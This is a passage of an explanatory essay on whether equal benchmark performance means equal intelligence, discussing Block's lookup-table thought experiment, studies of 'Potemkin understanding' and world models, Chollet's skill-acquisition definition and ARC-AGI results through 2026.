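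Claims about reliability need a record of failures. The Erdős benchmark has one, which supports the modest claim that in August 2026 the best of five models could solve about 3% of one expert's favourite hard problems for $300 each. OpenAI's manuscripts show a far greater range of successes but no comparable success rate. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, Noam Brown mentioned that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems.

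All of these tests give the model a question that somebody has already written. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it often much harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. A long proof may require a model to discover many such statements, so the results are some evidence of this skill, but not of the ability to decide which problems are worth solving. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI has been asked about this but has not answered.

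## Whether equal performance means equal intelligence

Both the loss definition and the task definition measure a system's intelligence only by its results. If two systems predict the same text equally well, or succeed at the same tasks under the same conditions, they count as equally intelligent under the corresponding definition, regardless of what happens inside them or how they acquired their skill. Critics have argued that both of these matter, describing a machine that performs perfectly without thinking and systems whose developers gave them skill through enormous amounts of practice.

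### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first makes the view as strong as he can. Judges in a Turing test may be gullible, so he drops the judge and grants that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also words the view in terms of a capacity to respond, so that a paralysed person or someone pretending to be stupid still counts as intelligent.

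Block then imagines a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the next line from one of them.

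The machine can reply sensibly to anything a person types during the hour, so it is intelligent by the definition. But it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves come from the grandmasters, so they are not evidence of his own intelligence.

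Block thinks beings can be intelligent without working as people do. If Martians talked and traded with humans for years and then turned out to process information quite differently, it would be chauvinism, in his view, to call them unintelligent. He denies intelligence only to systems that produce replies in certain ways, such as by looking them up in a table. He would call the table unintelligent even if it had come about by cosmic accident, so his objection isn't that its replies are borrowed.

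The example applies equally to the loss definition. A table that listed the true probability of each next token after every possible text would reach the lowest achievable loss just by looking up numbers.

John Vastola does not share Block's reaction. In *What is intelligence?* (2025), he imagines a book that gives the best response to any situation and says the book is obviously intelligent, though he doubts whether anyone could print it.

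### Whether an impossible machine is a fair example

Block roughly estimates the size of his table. If 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and gets about 3 × 10^367 possible inputs for each turn. With 50 turns, the table would need more than 10^18,000 entries (he gives 10^17,500).

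Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, because one imaginable counterexample refutes a claim about what a concept means. It does not refute the more modest claim that any system in the real universe that converses this well is intelligent. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think Alan Turing made only this second claim.

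Another way to exclude the table is to put a limit in the definition. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed also requiring a program to be of reasonable size, which forces it to compress its information about the world. The Hutter Prize similarly excludes giant tables by adding the size of the program to the score. Vastola defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals "under constraints", such as limited memory, time and energy. He argues that these limits explain why intelligent systems compute and learn instead of memorising every answer.

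Block considers a limit on computation that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested to him. Under this limit, the amount of searching a system does must not grow explosively as conversations get longer. Block first answers that this concedes his point, since the definition now refers to what happens inside the system. He also thinks the limit is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a table cut down to a small vocabulary might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail.

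His first answer is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone can measure a machine's size, speed and power consumption without knowing how it thinks, and the task definition already specifies conditions such as time and tools. His second is a better objection. The limit has to be set somewhere, and raising it slightly could make an unintelligent table count as intelligent. This is much stranger in a definition of thought than in a definition of capability, where it is tolerable because people expect results to depend on conditions.

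McDermott questions whether the table is unintelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and people accepted that it could think. An automatic procedure could then convert the program into a table by working out its reply to every possible conversation in advance. Programmers often make such conversions to save time, for example by replacing a routine that adds two digits with a table of 100 sums. He argues that if the original program had mental states, the converted version may have them too, and that people overlook this because they concentrate on the trivial lookup procedure and forget the enormous table it uses.

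This makes Block's verdict less certain but doesn't overturn it. The table of 100 sums gives the same answers as the routine, yet it is natural to say that someone did the adding when making the table and that nobody adds when reading it. If thinking is similar, it took place during the conversion. People disagree about this because they disagree about what thinking is, and no test of the finished table could settle that disagreement.

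### Passing one test and failing a related one

Block's imagined machine matches an intelligent person in every conversation that could occur. Real tests contain a few hundred questions, and a table of the answers would fit on a phone. Equal scores on a real test are therefore much weaker evidence of equal intelligence than a match in every possible conversation.

Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues studied this weakness in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can catch nearly everyone who hasn't grasped it. A language model might misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, and it could then answer all those questions correctly without understanding it. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the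 fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples, produce them or edit a text to fit the concept. The average failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples, where 1 is what guessing would give, and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

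The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, and the size of the gap between models and students matters more than whether there is one. Rhyme is an unusually hard case for a system that processes text as tokens and doesn't hear words. The models tested were from early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

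Keyon Vafa, one of the same researchers, has similarly asked whether a model that predicts a system accurately has learned the law that governs it. In a 2024 study, he and other colleagues trained models on taxi routes in New York. The models gave valid turns almost every time, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

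*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies the question to physics. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars, and it predicted later positions extremely well. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. They trained it briefly to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

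The model may not have needed Newton's law of gravitation to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them, and a model that learns the shapes of orbits can predict positions without calculating any force. The test also depends on a short period of further training, which might not reveal knowledge the model had represented in another form. Even so, the result counts against a simple version of the argument that good prediction requires understanding, because the model predicted its data almost perfectly but lacked the principle a physicist would use to explain them.

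These studies don't prove that performance can't define intelligence, though they are sometimes cited as proof. In each, the researchers found that the model lacked understanding by giving it another task, which it did badly. A person who defines capability by tasks can reply that the first test was too narrow and that the two abilities were never equal. The studies are a stronger objection to defining capability by loss, because loss measures only prediction. The difference could appear in the loss only if the text used to measure it happened to include a second task.

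### Skill bought with practice and built-in knowledge

Another objection concerns how a skilled system acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that developers can make a program as skilled at a task as they like by writing their own knowledge into it or giving it unlimited practice. He describes a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored with the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything else.

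OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 is his main real-world example. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could use only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born with skills like chess. A person who plays well must have learned the game using abilities that are also useful for other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. On Chollet's view, the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote the program, and the program itself has none.

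He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition uses four terms:

- The **scope** is the set of tasks under consideration, each with a value that reflects how much skill at it matters.
- **Priors** are the knowledge about a task that a system has before it starts to learn.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning.
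- **Generalization difficulty** is how far a good solution goes beyond what the system's priors and its training examples would supply.

He measures the last three with H, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result (Legg and Hutter's K). If S is the shortest program that solves the task well enough, S₀ the system before training, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, then

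priors = [H(S) − H(S given S₀)] / H(S)

generalization difficulty = H(S given R and S₀) / H(S)

Experience adds up how much each new piece of data shortens the description of S that is still missing, again divided by H(S). Leaving out the values of the tasks and the chance that learning fails, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over its scope. Suppose that S is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 40 of those bits, and the training examples supply another 30. One of them needs to see everything twice before it sinks in. A third system has the whole solution built in. All three end up equally skilled, with skill set at 1.

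| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes Block's machine. It stores every answer before the conversation starts, so its intelligence is zero by this formula, which agrees with Block's conclusion.

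Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the score can't be calculated exactly. The choice of scope is also subjective, as Chollet acknowledges, so the definition needs weights for tasks just as a benchmark average does. Built-in knowledge counts against a system twice, since it increases the denominator and usually reduces the generalization difficulty. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

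### Puzzles meant to resist practice

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was his attempt to put the idea into practice. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets three attempts to produce the exact answer. The original set had 1,000 tasks, 200 of them secret.

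The design deals with priors by using only knowledge that people seem to have from early childhood, such as objects, counting, goals and simple geometry. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. The secret tasks are supposed to require generalization because neither the system nor its developers have seen them. Three people with high IQs attempted the tasks, and each task was solved by at least one of them.

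Chollet listed several weaknesses in his benchmark. He had not measured how much generalization the tasks require, and he had no evidence that a good score would predict success at anything else. The tasks might also have been similar enough to allow shortcuts. A more basic problem is that the score is the share of tasks solved, with no adjustment for priors and experience. A model trained on most of the internet therefore gets the same credit for an answer as one with almost no prior knowledge or training data.

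### From near zero to near perfect, three times

For years, the puzzles were very hard for language models. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. In December of that year, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training tasks. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

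ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. Models that didn't write out their reasoning scored close to zero, and those that did scored below 10%. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it is closer to the learning efficiency in Chollet's definition. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reported these results for models:

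| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, setup with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two scores are from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the Foundation considers its result the one to use for comparisons. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context, the text it can draw on at any moment. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, while the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

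A gap of 37 points between two setups means that the score reflects the whole system, not just the model. A person who takes notes is still the same person, and good notes may be a fair way to learn a game. But if the engineers worked out what a player needs to remember, some of the skill was theirs, and Chollet's definition would count their work among the system's priors. For anyone who defines capability by tasks, the two scores are results under different conditions, and they conflict only if GPT-6 Astra is expected to have a single level of capability.

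The first results on each new version support Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all of the original puzzles, but its preview version scored less than half a percent on the new games. If high puzzle scores measured a general ability to learn, the model should have done far better. The failure is somewhat smaller than the scores suggest, because a model that finishes a game slowly also scores low.

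The later results are harder for Chollet to explain. In 2019, he said deep learning models could handle only situations close to their training data, and no method of the time seemed able to solve his puzzles. Systems built on deep learning have since mastered the puzzles and, with the right harness, the games. He can reply that the gains came when models began to reason at length about each problem, which is a way of adapting to it. That is plausible, since o3 did much better than GPT-4o, but it also means the deep learning he criticised was part of the solution.

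Scores alone can't show whether recent models learn more efficiently or have practiced more on similar tasks. Models took five years to do well on the original puzzles, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. The times could have shortened because models became better learners or because developers became quicker at preparing them for each new format. Chollet's formula would distinguish these explanations, but only if companies disclosed what their models had trained on and someone could measure how much of it was relevant.

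### Learning as one more task

Someone who defines capability by tasks can reply that learning a new game within 50 moves is itself a task, and so is working out a rule from three examples. If adaptability matters, tasks that test it can go on the list, and a system that learns quickly will then score higher than one that has only practised. Chollet comes close to conceding this when he writes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. ARC is a list of such tasks, and people report its results as percentages, as they do for other benchmarks.

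The answer covers what a system can learn from now on, but not how much training it has already needed. Suppose two models perform equally well on every task anyone could set today, including learning new games, but one needed a thousand times as much training as the other. Under the task definition, they are equally capable. By Chollet's definition, the model that needed less training is more intelligent if the extra training left the other with more relevant knowledge. Block's table is an extreme case. An hour's conversation can include a lesson, so the table would also contain sensible replies from a pupil who gradually understands it, and it would pass a test of learning without learning anything.

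In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, favor definitions of general AI based on what a system can learn to do over those based on what it can already do. They reject the latter because the list of tasks to test would never end. As a goal for the field, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Andrew Marble also argued against task-based definitions in a January 2026 essay.

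They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's but object to two parts of his. He calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They also reject human performance as the standard for progress, because systems that improve by playing against themselves can exceed it without imitating anyone.

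Speed of learning is a sensible measure, but it shares the problems of a task list. Testers still have to choose which new skills to test, what level counts as having learned them, and whether to measure speed in examples, hours or computation. The paper limits the range to tasks with "utility" but leaves others to define the term. Its measure also lacks Chollet's correction for priors, so a model that had already been trained on a task without the testers' knowledge would appear to learn it almost instantly and get an excellent score for adaptability.

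Whether past training should count depends on what someone wants to know. An employer choosing between the two equally fast learners has no reason to care how much training each one needed. A researcher deciding which training method to develop further has good reason to care, because the more efficient method may produce a better model from the same data. The word "intelligent" can apply to either the finished model or the process that made it.
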